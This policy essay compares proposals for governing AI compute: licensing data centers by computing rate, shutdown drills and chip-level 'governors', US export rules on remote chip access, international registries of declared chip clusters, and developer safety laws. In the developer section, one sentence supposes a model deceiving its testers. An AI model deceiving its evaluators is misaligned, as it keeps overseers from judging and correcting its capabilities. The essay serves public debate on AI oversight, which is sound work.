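Suppose a company registers a new cluster of 200,000 chips, and the entry shows that the company has never tested a way to shut it down. Officials can ask the company to fix this, but unless another law applies, the company can switch the cluster on anyway. If the company needed a license, officials could refuse one until the cluster passed a shutdown test, or let it open with only some of the chips running.

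People who favor licensing are mostly worried about irreversible harm. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, for example, a fine can't undo the theft. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the applicant, who has to show that a site meets the license conditions. Under a registry, officials have to discover that a site is unsafe.

### Licensing by computing rate

Two of the most detailed proposals come from people who want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In *A Narrow Path* (2025), Miotti and colleagues propose measures to prevent it for 20 years. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre wants to "close the gates" to both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match the full range of human abilities.

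Both plans would impose controls such as licensing on computing above a lower threshold and make computing above an upper threshold illegal. *Taking control* (2023) proposed an earlier version based on the total computation used in training, with a ban on AGI development above 10^24 FLOP.

The newer plans also limit the computing rate, in FLOP/s. Officials can estimate a site's rate from its chips before any training starts, while the total computation also depends on how long the training run lasts. A cluster rated at 10^18 FLOP/s and running at full speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. Real clusters run below their rated speed and would take longer.

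A briefing from ControlAI, the campaign group that published *A Narrow Path*, describes two of the licenses. Developers would need a training license for any model above 10^25 FLOP, which would require detailed plans for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures. Cloud companies and data centers with more than 10^17 FLOP/s of computing capacity, about seven ordinary H100 servers, would need a compute license. A site at that threshold would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the low threshold makes sense mainly as a way to stop developers from spreading a training run over many small sites.

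In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They found that one of these, *A Narrow Path*, includes on-site inspectors, checks on cloud customers, reports on computing use, a registry of chip locations and kill-switches. They give its upper threshold as 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 5,000 H100s. If that limit applied to whole sites, Colossus 2 would have almost 300 times the permitted capacity, and its owner would have to dismantle nearly all of it.

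Aguirre's plan would start with the US government asking companies that are based in the country, do business there or use American-made chips to pause all new training runs above 10^27 FLOP. The government would encourage other countries to do the same, and could lift the pause if those countries refused. Within about a year, companies would have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chipmakers would face new requirements. Koopmanschap and Barten give the lower threshold for computing rate as 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 500 H100s.

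The upper limits in Aguirre's plan are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference (running a trained model). The inference limit would apply to the cluster that runs a given model, not necessarily to the whole building. Colossus 2 has nearly 30 times as much computing power as the inference limit allows, but it could apparently stay open if its owner divided the chips among separate models that each stayed under the limit.

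Keep the Future Human also describes how officials could enforce a license through the chips. A "governor" outside the company would approve a certain amount of computation, and the chips would need new permission once they had used it up. If the governor approved only a little at a time, it could turn a model off by withholding the next approval, and officials would not have to go to court or send anyone to the site.

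Such a chip would need a digital license stating how much computation it may perform, a meter to count that computation, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how the chip could detect a forged license. The licensing body would sign each license with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature against a matching public key in memory that nobody can alter. Intel already sells licenses that unlock features on some of its chips, but research on using such licenses to govern AI is at an early stage. Governments could start issuing ordinary licenses to operators much sooner.

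A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. *Taking control* acknowledges that new algorithms keep making AI systems more powerful for the same amount of computing, and a commenter on *A Narrow Path* objected that regulating large data centers would do little to block such progress. Officials could lower the threshold, but they would then have to license many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could still control known sites, at greater cost, but would find hidden ones much harder to detect.

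The upper thresholds make sense only to someone who thinks governments must prevent superintelligence. The case for the lower ones is broader, because a government might want well-guarded data centers even if it did not want to limit what they compute.

### What a license could require

A license condition is useful only if officials can tell when an operator breaks it. Some conditions are much easier to check than others.

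Physical and cyber security are fairly easy to test. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes three levels of protection. The basic level is ordinary commercial cybersecurity. Sites that train large models would need penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and "zero-trust" networks, which check every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. Sites used for national security would need protection built into the hardware. An operator could show compliance with an independent report on its latest penetration test, including how it fixed the weaknesses, and officials could send their own team to repeat the test.

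The same proposal would have intelligence agencies vet the staff at the most sensitive sites. Officials could compare the list of cleared workers with door-access records. The list would have to include contractors, since a cooling technician may get closer to the chips than most of the company's engineers do.

Customer records would show who rents the computing power and who ultimately owns the renter. Auditors could pick customers at random and trace their ownership through company registers. The operator of a colocation site does not know its tenants' customers, so the license would have to require the operator to include the same record-keeping duty in its leases.

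Workload logs would record how many chips each job used, for how long and for which customer. These records would reveal a very large training run without exposing the developer's code. An operator could falsify the log, so inspectors would need to compare it with electricity records or ask the developer to rerun part of a job. Aguirre's plan includes a cryptographic proof that a training run used particular code, data and computing power. Until such proofs work reliably at scale, officials could not rely on the logs alone.

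Incident reporting is the hardest condition to enforce, because an operator that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may be hiding a break-in. A deadline like the 24 hours in the British bill helps only once the operator admits that something happened. Officials could inspect internal repair and security records, protect whistleblowers, and punish concealment far more heavily than the incident itself.

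Inspector access is simpler, since an operator complies by letting inspectors in. Seven of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. The license would need to specify how much notice inspectors must give and which rooms and records they may see. Otherwise, operators and inspectors could have to negotiate these terms at each visit.

A drill is the best evidence that a shutdown procedure works. The operator would stop every job on part of the cluster and then cut the power while inspectors timed the process. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as a reliable last resort, because an operator can switch off all the chips in a building from one place. But a drill cannot show that no copy of a model is running elsewhere. Dropping a gigawatt of demand at once could also disturb the grid, so the grid operator would need to help write the procedure.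 The license should also state who can order a shutdown, so that this is settled before an emergency.

Data centers can grow within weeks, so a license should limit a site's power or number of chips and require the operator to apply again before exceeding that limit. Annual renewal would be too slow for the fastest-growing sites. Regulators could check compliance using utility meters and delivery records.

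Limits on transfer would keep an approved operator from selling the site or its chips to someone who could not get a license. Officials could check the chips' serial numbers against an inventory and require operators to get consent before changing ownership or adding a major tenant. If officials licensed only the building, a buyer might inherit permission they had granted because they trusted the seller.

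### Export control, the nearest working example

The United States does not license AI data centers at home, but it licenses exports of the chips used in foreign ones and has begun to use those licenses to set conditions for the data centers' operators.

The first attempt was the Data Center Validated End User program, which took effect in October 2024. Exporters of advanced chips often needed a license for each transaction, but under the program BIS would examine a foreign data center once, and exporters could then ship to it without separate licenses. Operators might have to describe their customers, security and compliance procedures in detail, and the host country would have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The authorization was close to a facility license, but an operator could still open a data center without it if the operator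 had enough chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have gone much further. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025), and it split the data center authorization in two. Companies from the United States or certain allied countries could apply for "universal" status, which would let them build data centers in most of the world under a single approval. Companies based elsewhere could apply for "national" status, which covered only specified locations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Neither status was open to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, and neither allowed building there.

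A universal authorization in effect licensed a trusted company. Officials would not have had to review every building, but they would have learned less about each one. They never got to test this approach, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule and abolished the data center program in November 2026.

The rule that BIS issued in its place, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. (Following a presidential order, the text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence".) It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS takes comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

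The new rule targets Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy advanced US chips and instead rented them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

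A supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold counts only the computing these customers receive, whatever the data center's total size, and a single tenant could be enough to exceed it. Operators cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that share work.

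For a licensing system, the most important feature is that the duty to get a license continues after the chips are delivered. Suppose an operator in Japan buys 5,000 advanced chips for local customers and a year later decides to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a license even though no chip has moved. If the operator refuses to tell its chip supplier enough about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a violation, so operators that want more chips have a strong reason to provide this information.

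Data centers that already served these customers on a significant scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that keep serving them without one could "face future export restrictions". The requirement does not apply to computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

A separate provision requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports listing the parties, product, quantity and total processing performance (TPP), according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a license unless they involve only preapproved companies, according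 to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The November rule shows that a government can impose duties on operators by controlling a supply they need. But it is a poor model for the content of a safety license. It mainly concerns who the customers are, so a data center with no Chinese tenants could comply fully without a working shutdown procedure. It also does not cover data centers inside the United States, where most of the largest sites are. Licensing domestic sites would probably require a new statute.

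Even the authority for the November rule is uncertain. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over cloud access, but Congress has not passed the bill. The law firm WilmerHale argues in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that it is unclear whether existing law supports the whole rule. BIS also claims that its rules have restricted some of these rental arrangements since 2023, a claim that another firm, Morrison Foerster, calls contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A new licensing law should specify which past conduct it covers, or companies may spend more effort defending old contracts than meeting the new conditions.

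### Trading security for faster permits

Governments could also get some of the same safeguards by offering operators incentives. The Institute for Progress proposed in 2025 that the US government create "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 GW, three or four times the size of Colossus 2. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, AI and computing companies would commit to protecting their technology from foreign governments.

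The Institute bases its argument on a market failure. Protection against a skilled state-backed hacking group is expensive and slows a company down, so a developer that pays for it may fall behind one that does not. Faster access to electricity could make up for the expense and delay. A license would address the same problem by requiring every competitor to have this protection, at least within one country.

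The Centre for Future Generations wants similar zones in the European Union, where getting permits for a data center often takes more than 48 months. Officials would choose former industrial sites, such as closed coal plants, and complete the environmental assessments in advance. A developer would then submit one application through a single portal. If the project met a published checklist, with criteria such as noise and water use, the developer could expect approval within 180 days. If officials had not objected by then, construction could begin.

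These bargains are easier to pass into law than a licensing requirement because companies gain something from them. The United States has already made similar deals. In May 2025 it agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import large numbers of advanced chips, with strict security and reporting duties for selected users, according to Mondaq (2026).

A company can, however, decline to build in a zone. The first Colossus site reportedly went into operation in about four months, partly because its owner took over an abandoned factory that already had most of its permits. A developer in that position would gain little from a 180-day process and could avoid the security duties by staying outside the zone. The government also loses bargaining power once it has provided the benefits, because it can't easily take back a power plant. It would do better to release them in stages, for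 example by approving each new block of power only after the site had passed a security test. Zones could improve security at many new sites, but they can't guarantee a minimum standard everywhere.

### Who would decide, and how quickly

A licensing law must name a decision-maker, and none of the obvious candidates has all the necessary skills. An energy regulator understands power plants but not cyberattacks, while an export office knows about chips and foreign owners but has little experience of shutdown drills. Miotti and colleagues want national AI regulators to be independent of politicians. The November rule is far from that ideal. BIS administers it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale sees this as a sign that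 agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. This arrangement could leave applicants unsure whose approval they need.

The standard for approval matters as much as the choice of agency. BIS will review data center applications case by case, which lets it respond to unusual facts but makes decisions hard to predict. The European zones would use a checklist, which is better for anything officials can measure, such as whether a site passed a penetration test. A checklist would not work for judging whether a planned training run is too dangerous, because no accepted test for that exists. A facility license is easier to defend when it covers only the facility and leaves the model to be regulated by rules for developers.

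The number of staff needed would depend mostly on the threshold. Suppose four inspectors spent two weeks at each site twice a year. For 100 sites, about as many as Epoch AI tracks, a government would need roughly 35 full-time inspectors. If a threshold of 50 chips brought in 5,000 sites, the government would need about 1,800, not counting staff who review applications. People with the right skills could also earn far more at the companies they inspect. These staffing problems are a good reason to begin with the largest sites, even if officials expect to lower the threshold later.

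A government that can refuse licenses can also use them to favor particular companies. Export policy already treats companies differently depending on their nationality and whether the government has preapproved them. There may be sound security reasons for this, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company was approved because it is trusted or because it is well connected. Policy also changes quickly. The US government approved sales of some advanced chips to Chinese customers in December 2025, and in January 2026 BIS relaxed its review policy to match in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Ten months later it restricted the rental of similar chips to Chinese companies abroad. A company planning a campus that will run for 15 years cannot rely on rules that change this fast. Published criteria, written reasons for each decision and a right of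 appeal would make favoritism harder, though a determined government could still find ways around them.

Licensing delays would be expensive for operators. The Institute for Progress puts the capital cost of a data center with H100 chips at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year if the equipment lasts four years. At that rate, 100,000 idle chips would cost their owner about $94 million a month. Operators would accept demanding conditions to avoid that loss, but the same pressure would let officials extract concessions unrelated to safety. Officials should therefore settle the main conditions before construction and leave only tests of the finished site for the end.

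A deadline for decisions would help, but the law must also specify what happens if officials miss it. Automatic approval, as in the European proposal, is reasonable for noise limits at a site officials have already assessed, but it would be a mistake for a safety license because an understaffed agency would end up approving sites it had not had time to examine. Automatic refusal would let officials block a project by doing nothing. A provisional license could avoid both problems by letting the operator run a limited share of the chips while a court or a more senior official forced a decision.

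Withdrawing a license would be harder than refusing one, because millions of people might depend on the site by then. If officials could only close the site, they would probably tolerate a good deal of misconduct before doing so. They would need smaller penalties, such as barring the operator from installing new chips, suspending one customer or capping the site's power until the operator fixed the problem.

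## The case for an international registry of declared facilities

A national license covers only the data centers in that country. If the United States limited the size of its data centers, Chinese developers could keep building, and China has the same reason not to act alone. Each government might accept a limit if it could see that the other was keeping to it. That would require knowing how much computing capacity the other had, and where. Supporters of an international registry therefore want states to declare their AI data centers to one another or to a shared body.

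### Why rivals would need to see each other's capacity

A government that makes its developers protect a dangerous model from theft gains little if terrorists can steal a similar one from a careless rival. Baker and colleagues argue that unilateral restraint can leave a country behind without making the world much safer. So even a government that takes the risk seriously may do nothing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) roughly estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped, it estimates that developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

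The list of sites comes first because most other checks depend on it. Suppose two countries agree not to carry out training runs above a certain size. They could check compliance through compute accounting, a method described by Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Each data center would log what its chips did, inspectors would check the log, and the operator would show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day to account for. But if the country has another 10,000 chips that inspectors don't know about, even a perfect log from the first site does little to show that the country is keeping the agreement.

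Trade gives both sides another reason to take part. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries partly because it cannot see what buyers do with the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how the chips are used, American companies might sell more of them abroad and foreign buyers might get chips for harmless uses that the current rules block.

### Declare, track, watch, search

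Most proposals follow roughly the same sequence. States first declare the facilities they already have. From then on, new chips go only to declared sites, which is feasible because so few factories can make the chips. Inspectors or instruments monitor those sites for forbidden work, while intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and satellites help reveal anything a state left out.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that tracking new chips makes the search much easier. If no new chips can reach hidden sites, investigators only have to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began, and those wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

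Better algorithms, however, make hidden chips more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could do in three years what would take 27,000 today. A hidden stock that seemed too small to matter when states signed could therefore become dangerous before it wore out, which is why their agreement would also restrict research on algorithms.

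Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would make states gather their chips into monitored facilities.

### The Scher draft

The draft agreement is the most detailed of these plans, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict, since developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. The registry is meant to enforce this ban, but states could adopt a similar registry with a looser limit or none.

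A state would have to declare every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on the same job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, as would a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Someone could therefore do a small unmonitored run on undeclared chips, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical.

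Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also need approval to move chips, which they would have to request at least 14 days in advance. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed, so a state could not explain missing chips by claiming it had scrapped them.

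A large data center could stay where it is, under its existing owner, if inspectors could reach it and monitor its activity. The draft suggests that they should be able to get there from an international airport within 12 hours. Smaller clusters might have to move. A university with 40 H100s in a basement, for example, would probably have to send them to a monitored data center and use them over the internet. A company with ten H100s could keep them in its office, as long as it did not combine them with others or move them to avoid monitoring. States would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales for buyers assembling a larger cluster.

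The draft's deadlines don't fit together. Article V gives states 120 days to find, count and gather all covered clusters. Under the timeline in an appendix, states would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. A state that followed the appendix could be in breach of Article V for more than a year and a half. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and discuss a staged deadline, though they worry that it would give states more time to hide chips. A staged deadline still seems better, because a few large facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, and a deadline that honest states cannot meet would make it harder to tell delay from cheating.

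A new Coalition Technical Body would keep the register. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would appoint the body's head and could veto its decisions. The body would have to pass everything it learned to both countries unfiltered.

Other members would not have this right. Japan, for instance, would hand over its chips' serial numbers, which the United States and China would both receive, but might never see theirs. Japan might insist on joining the council, which could add members, but each new council member would have a veto.

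The vetoes create a more serious problem. If a country suspected that another had an undeclared site, it could request a challenge inspection, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China, the two countries with the most computing capacity to hide, could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and other countries could still investigate with their own intelligence agencies, but inspectors would be kept out. A better rule would take away a council member's vote when the suspected site is on its territory.

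### Who would hold the registry, and how much rivals would learn

Scher and colleagues would give the two main rivals nearly all the information because they expect that neither rival would trust an international agency's assurances. Other proposals are designed to reveal less.

Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so their system could ignore small clusters, such as one in a university basement. A state would declare what its large data centers were doing, and a verifier would preferably use technology that can confirm the declaration without revealing the model, data or code. For example, China might learn that an American training run complied with an agreed rule without learning how the model worked. Much of this technology does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could centralize information and power,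 and they would require several parties to approve any use of a verification system to enforce rules.

The 2024 plan by Scher and Thiergart begins with self-reporting. International inspectors would visit the declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. States could begin this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Later, chips might report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. They could reveal only their general area, so a rival might confirm that 50,000 of them were still in Texas without learning the address. The chips would first need better protection against tampering, because a state that extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

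Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, also relies on declared chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it combines a registry of chip locations with production tracking, factory inspections, on-site inspectors, challenge inspections and a requirement that an authority approve some training runs in advance. Owners would not have to move their chips into fewer buildings, which makes the proposal easier for small owners to accept but leaves inspectors with more places to visit.

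*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chipmakers report to an internationally coordinated registry in a standard format, with international or national inspectors auditing the reports. Sellers would also check who their customers were, and records would follow each chip from owner to owner. This would reduce the need to trust a government's description of its own data centers, since the first report would come from the company that made the chips. But a sales record may show who bought a chip without showing which building it is in, so inspectors would still need another source for addresses.

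The proposals differ on secrecy partly because they have different purposes. A rival needs to know about almost every chip to enforce a near-total ban, but needs far less information to check that the largest models have passed a safety test. The Scher draft also allows members to sabotage or attack facilities as a last resort, so a state giving a rival exact coordinates would have to consider how the rival might use them.

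A limited exchange of information seems more realistic for a first agreement. States could give one another the approximate location, total computing capacity and operator of each very large site, and keep the chips' serial numbers in domestic records, which inspectors could sample. This exchange would not be enough to enforce a ban, but neither side would have to give up much before it knew whether the other was honest.

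### From national registries to an international one

An international body could not collect all this information by itself. National governments would do most of the searching for clusters, since they can require owners to report, obtain sales records and send police to a suspicious warehouse. *A Narrow Path* and the other licensing plans would give them some of the powers they need. A proposal by Belfield, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), combines national rules based on computing capacity with an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

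In the Scher draft, an operator would report its chips to its own government. The government would compare the report with chipmakers' sales records and look for missing clusters, then send its register to the technical body. International inspectors would check samples of the sales records, visit sites and interview technicians, because a government might leave a site of its own off its register. The early rounds of checks would at least show which countries kept good records.

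Existing national systems are poorly suited to an international registry. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1.2 kilowatts including its share of the other computing equipment. The EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold therefore corresponds to about 400 H100s, the British bill's lower threshold of 1 MW to about 800, and the 25 MW threshold in two of the US bills to more than 20,000. The Scher draft would require a declaration at just over 16 H100s. A US registry built for energy reporting could leave out a cluster of 15,000 H100s, and none of the national systems was designed to list chips by serial number.

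Before countries combined their lists, they would have to settle at least these matters:

- **The unit.** Scher and colleagues rate an H100 by its speed on 16-bit numbers, which is half the 8-bit figure that Epoch AI uses. If one country used each convention without saying so, identical clusters would appear to differ by a factor of two. Total processing performance avoids this.
- **The boundary of a site.** The Scher draft counts even distant machines together if they have a fast enough connection, while Epoch AI's definition depends on distance and ownership. Countries that used different rules could not compare their site counts.
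- **Who declares.** Microsoft uses the Sines campus in Portugal. If Portugal declared every site on its territory and the United States declared every site its companies use, the same chips would appear twice. A rule that the host country declares the site, and lists the foreign owner and main customers, would avoid this.
- **The date.** At the current rate of growth, a figure from January and one from December are hardly comparable. All countries should report for the same day.
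- **Permission to share.** The EU would probably have to amend its confidentiality clause before sending site records to an international body. Any new national registry should say from the start whether, and with whom, officials may share its contents.

Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments do not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear agreement with the IAEA and the United States, under which it accepts IAEA inspections.

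Export controls offer another route to an international registry. The 2025 paper *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* discusses secure devices that could check what AI chips are doing. It suggests that the United States could first require these devices in data centers abroad as a condition of buying American chips. Governments could then extend them to leading developers' own sites and to other data centers where those developers might run secret projects. Eventually, an international body would keep a database of all powerful AI chips. The plan was to start in the middle group of countries under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded. The replacement rule mainly targets Chinese customers, so China is unlikely to see it as the start of a shared registry.

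### Where diplomacy stands

No government appears to have formally proposed that states declare their AI data centers to one another. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and the plans it discusses come from researchers.

In 2024, the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel lets officials ask about an emergency, but it does not oblige either country to reveal what it has built.

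Scher and colleagues sketch how such talks might develop. The two governments would first make limited declarations about chips and research. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centers that run them. Other countries could start by disclosing how many data centers they have above an agreed size. Governments would negotiate limits and the full register only later. The September channel resembles part of the second stage, but exchanging confidential reports would be a much larger step.

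*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* objects that the international proposals depend on technology that is not ready, such as reliable meters inside chips. This is a strong objection to verifying every training run, but it has little force against exchanging lists of large sites, because inspectors can check those lists by counting servers by hand.

Political will could also appear suddenly. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, led to rapid international cooperation. If an AI disaster had the same effect, 120 days would be very little time for a country that had never counted its clusters.

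### What skeptics say

The leading country may have the most to lose from an agreement that limits training. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead in AI under such an agreement. Scher and Thiergart say that international cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through export controls and very strong protection of model weights. It could then regulate the most advanced AI by regulating its own companies, at least for a while. But that might not last long if Scher and colleagues are right that China is only about six months behind.

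If the United States and China exchanged lists of facilities without agreeing to any limits, the United States would probably gain more information than it gave away, because so much about its largest sites is already public. Much less is public about China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country, a range so wide that even a partial declaration would be useful. China might therefore refuse, or ask for looser export controls in return. Owners of smuggled chips would also be reluctant to declare them without a promise that the United States would not use the information to punish them or their suppliers.

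Accurate figures could even speed up the race. A government that discovered it was further behind than it thought might build more, and a registry that set no limits would not stop it.

Skeptics also worry that a false declaration would be worse than none, because a rival might trust it and cut back. Suppose a country declares a million H100s and hides another 20,000. Its register is 98 percent complete, but the hidden chips, running at half speed, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours and 10^26 in about two months.

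A declaration makes hiding a data center riskier, because discovery of the site would then prove that the country lied, not only that it has another data center. The country must also keep its false declaration consistent with chip sales and electricity use at every update. The danger comes from relying on a register too soon, so states should exchange lists for a year or two and compare them with their own intelligence before accepting any limit that depends on them.

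Countries outside the agreement are harder to deal with. The Scher draft would, by default, bar members from selling them AI chips or the equipment to make them, which gives them a reason to join. Members could still rent computing to outsiders, but only from monitored sites. These rules would not remove the chips that outsiders already own, and the draft only encourages members to look for dangerous work in those countries. A state could also join, build up its capacity and then leave. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters, but it might refuse. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

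The draft also does not require members to declare clusters outside their jurisdiction, so a data center that an American or Chinese company rents in a non-member country might not appear in any register. Members could close part of this gap by requiring their companies to report large amounts of computing they own or rent abroad. The host country would not have to agree to this, but inspectors would still need its permission to enter the building.

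## The case for regulating developers instead, or adding no facility rules

A developer that rents computing abroad will not appear in its country's list of local data centers, but its government can still regulate the company. This is one reason most AI safety bills now before the US Congress target developers. Other opponents of a registry want no new duties for data centers at all. The two camps agree on little else, since one usually wants more regulation of AI and the other wants less.

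### Why the building may be the wrong target

A data center can train a dangerous model one month and run film recommendations the next, and it will look the same from outside. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned memo apparently written in 2023, favors licensing hardware but still says that the danger lies in what people do with the chips.

Data center operators often can't see what their computers are being used for, because customers run their own software. Operators can measure electricity use and network traffic, but they can't tell from either whether a model could help someone design a virus.

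Some dangerous work also needs little hardware. Someone with a copy of a powerful model can fine-tune it (train it a little further) for a purpose such as writing cyberweapons. According to the memo, one person could do this with few chips, so no practical facility threshold would cover it. A rule for developers probably would not stop that person either, but it could stop the model's developer from releasing the weights in the first place.

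### What developer rules can reach

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of the most powerful models. California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, so a developer can't get under the threshold by dividing the work among sites. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq.

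The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would move such rules to the federal level. Developers would have to publish information about their most capable models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it had not become law.

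Operators could supply little of the information these laws require. For example, if a model deceived its testers, the developer might know within hours, but the operator providing the power and cooling would probably never find out.

A model registry would list models instead of buildings. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments require developers to register their most capable models before public release and to review the entries twice a year. Each entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used to develop it, its security and the results of any safety tests. Most of the information would stay confidential, and developers would not need a license. Officials could fine developers a percentage of their annual revenue for failing to register.

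McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers to enforce the rule. A bank that wanted to use a powerful model would have to check that the developer had registered it, so an unregistered model would be hard to sell. This would have little effect on a developer that kept its model to itself. Officials also might not learn of a training run until it had finished, because developers could wait until just before release to register. Still, a facility registry could borrow the idea by requiring utilities to check that a large site is registered before connecting it.

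### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill on September 23, 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

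The company would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill therefore combines a developer license with model approval. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the "corporate death penalty".

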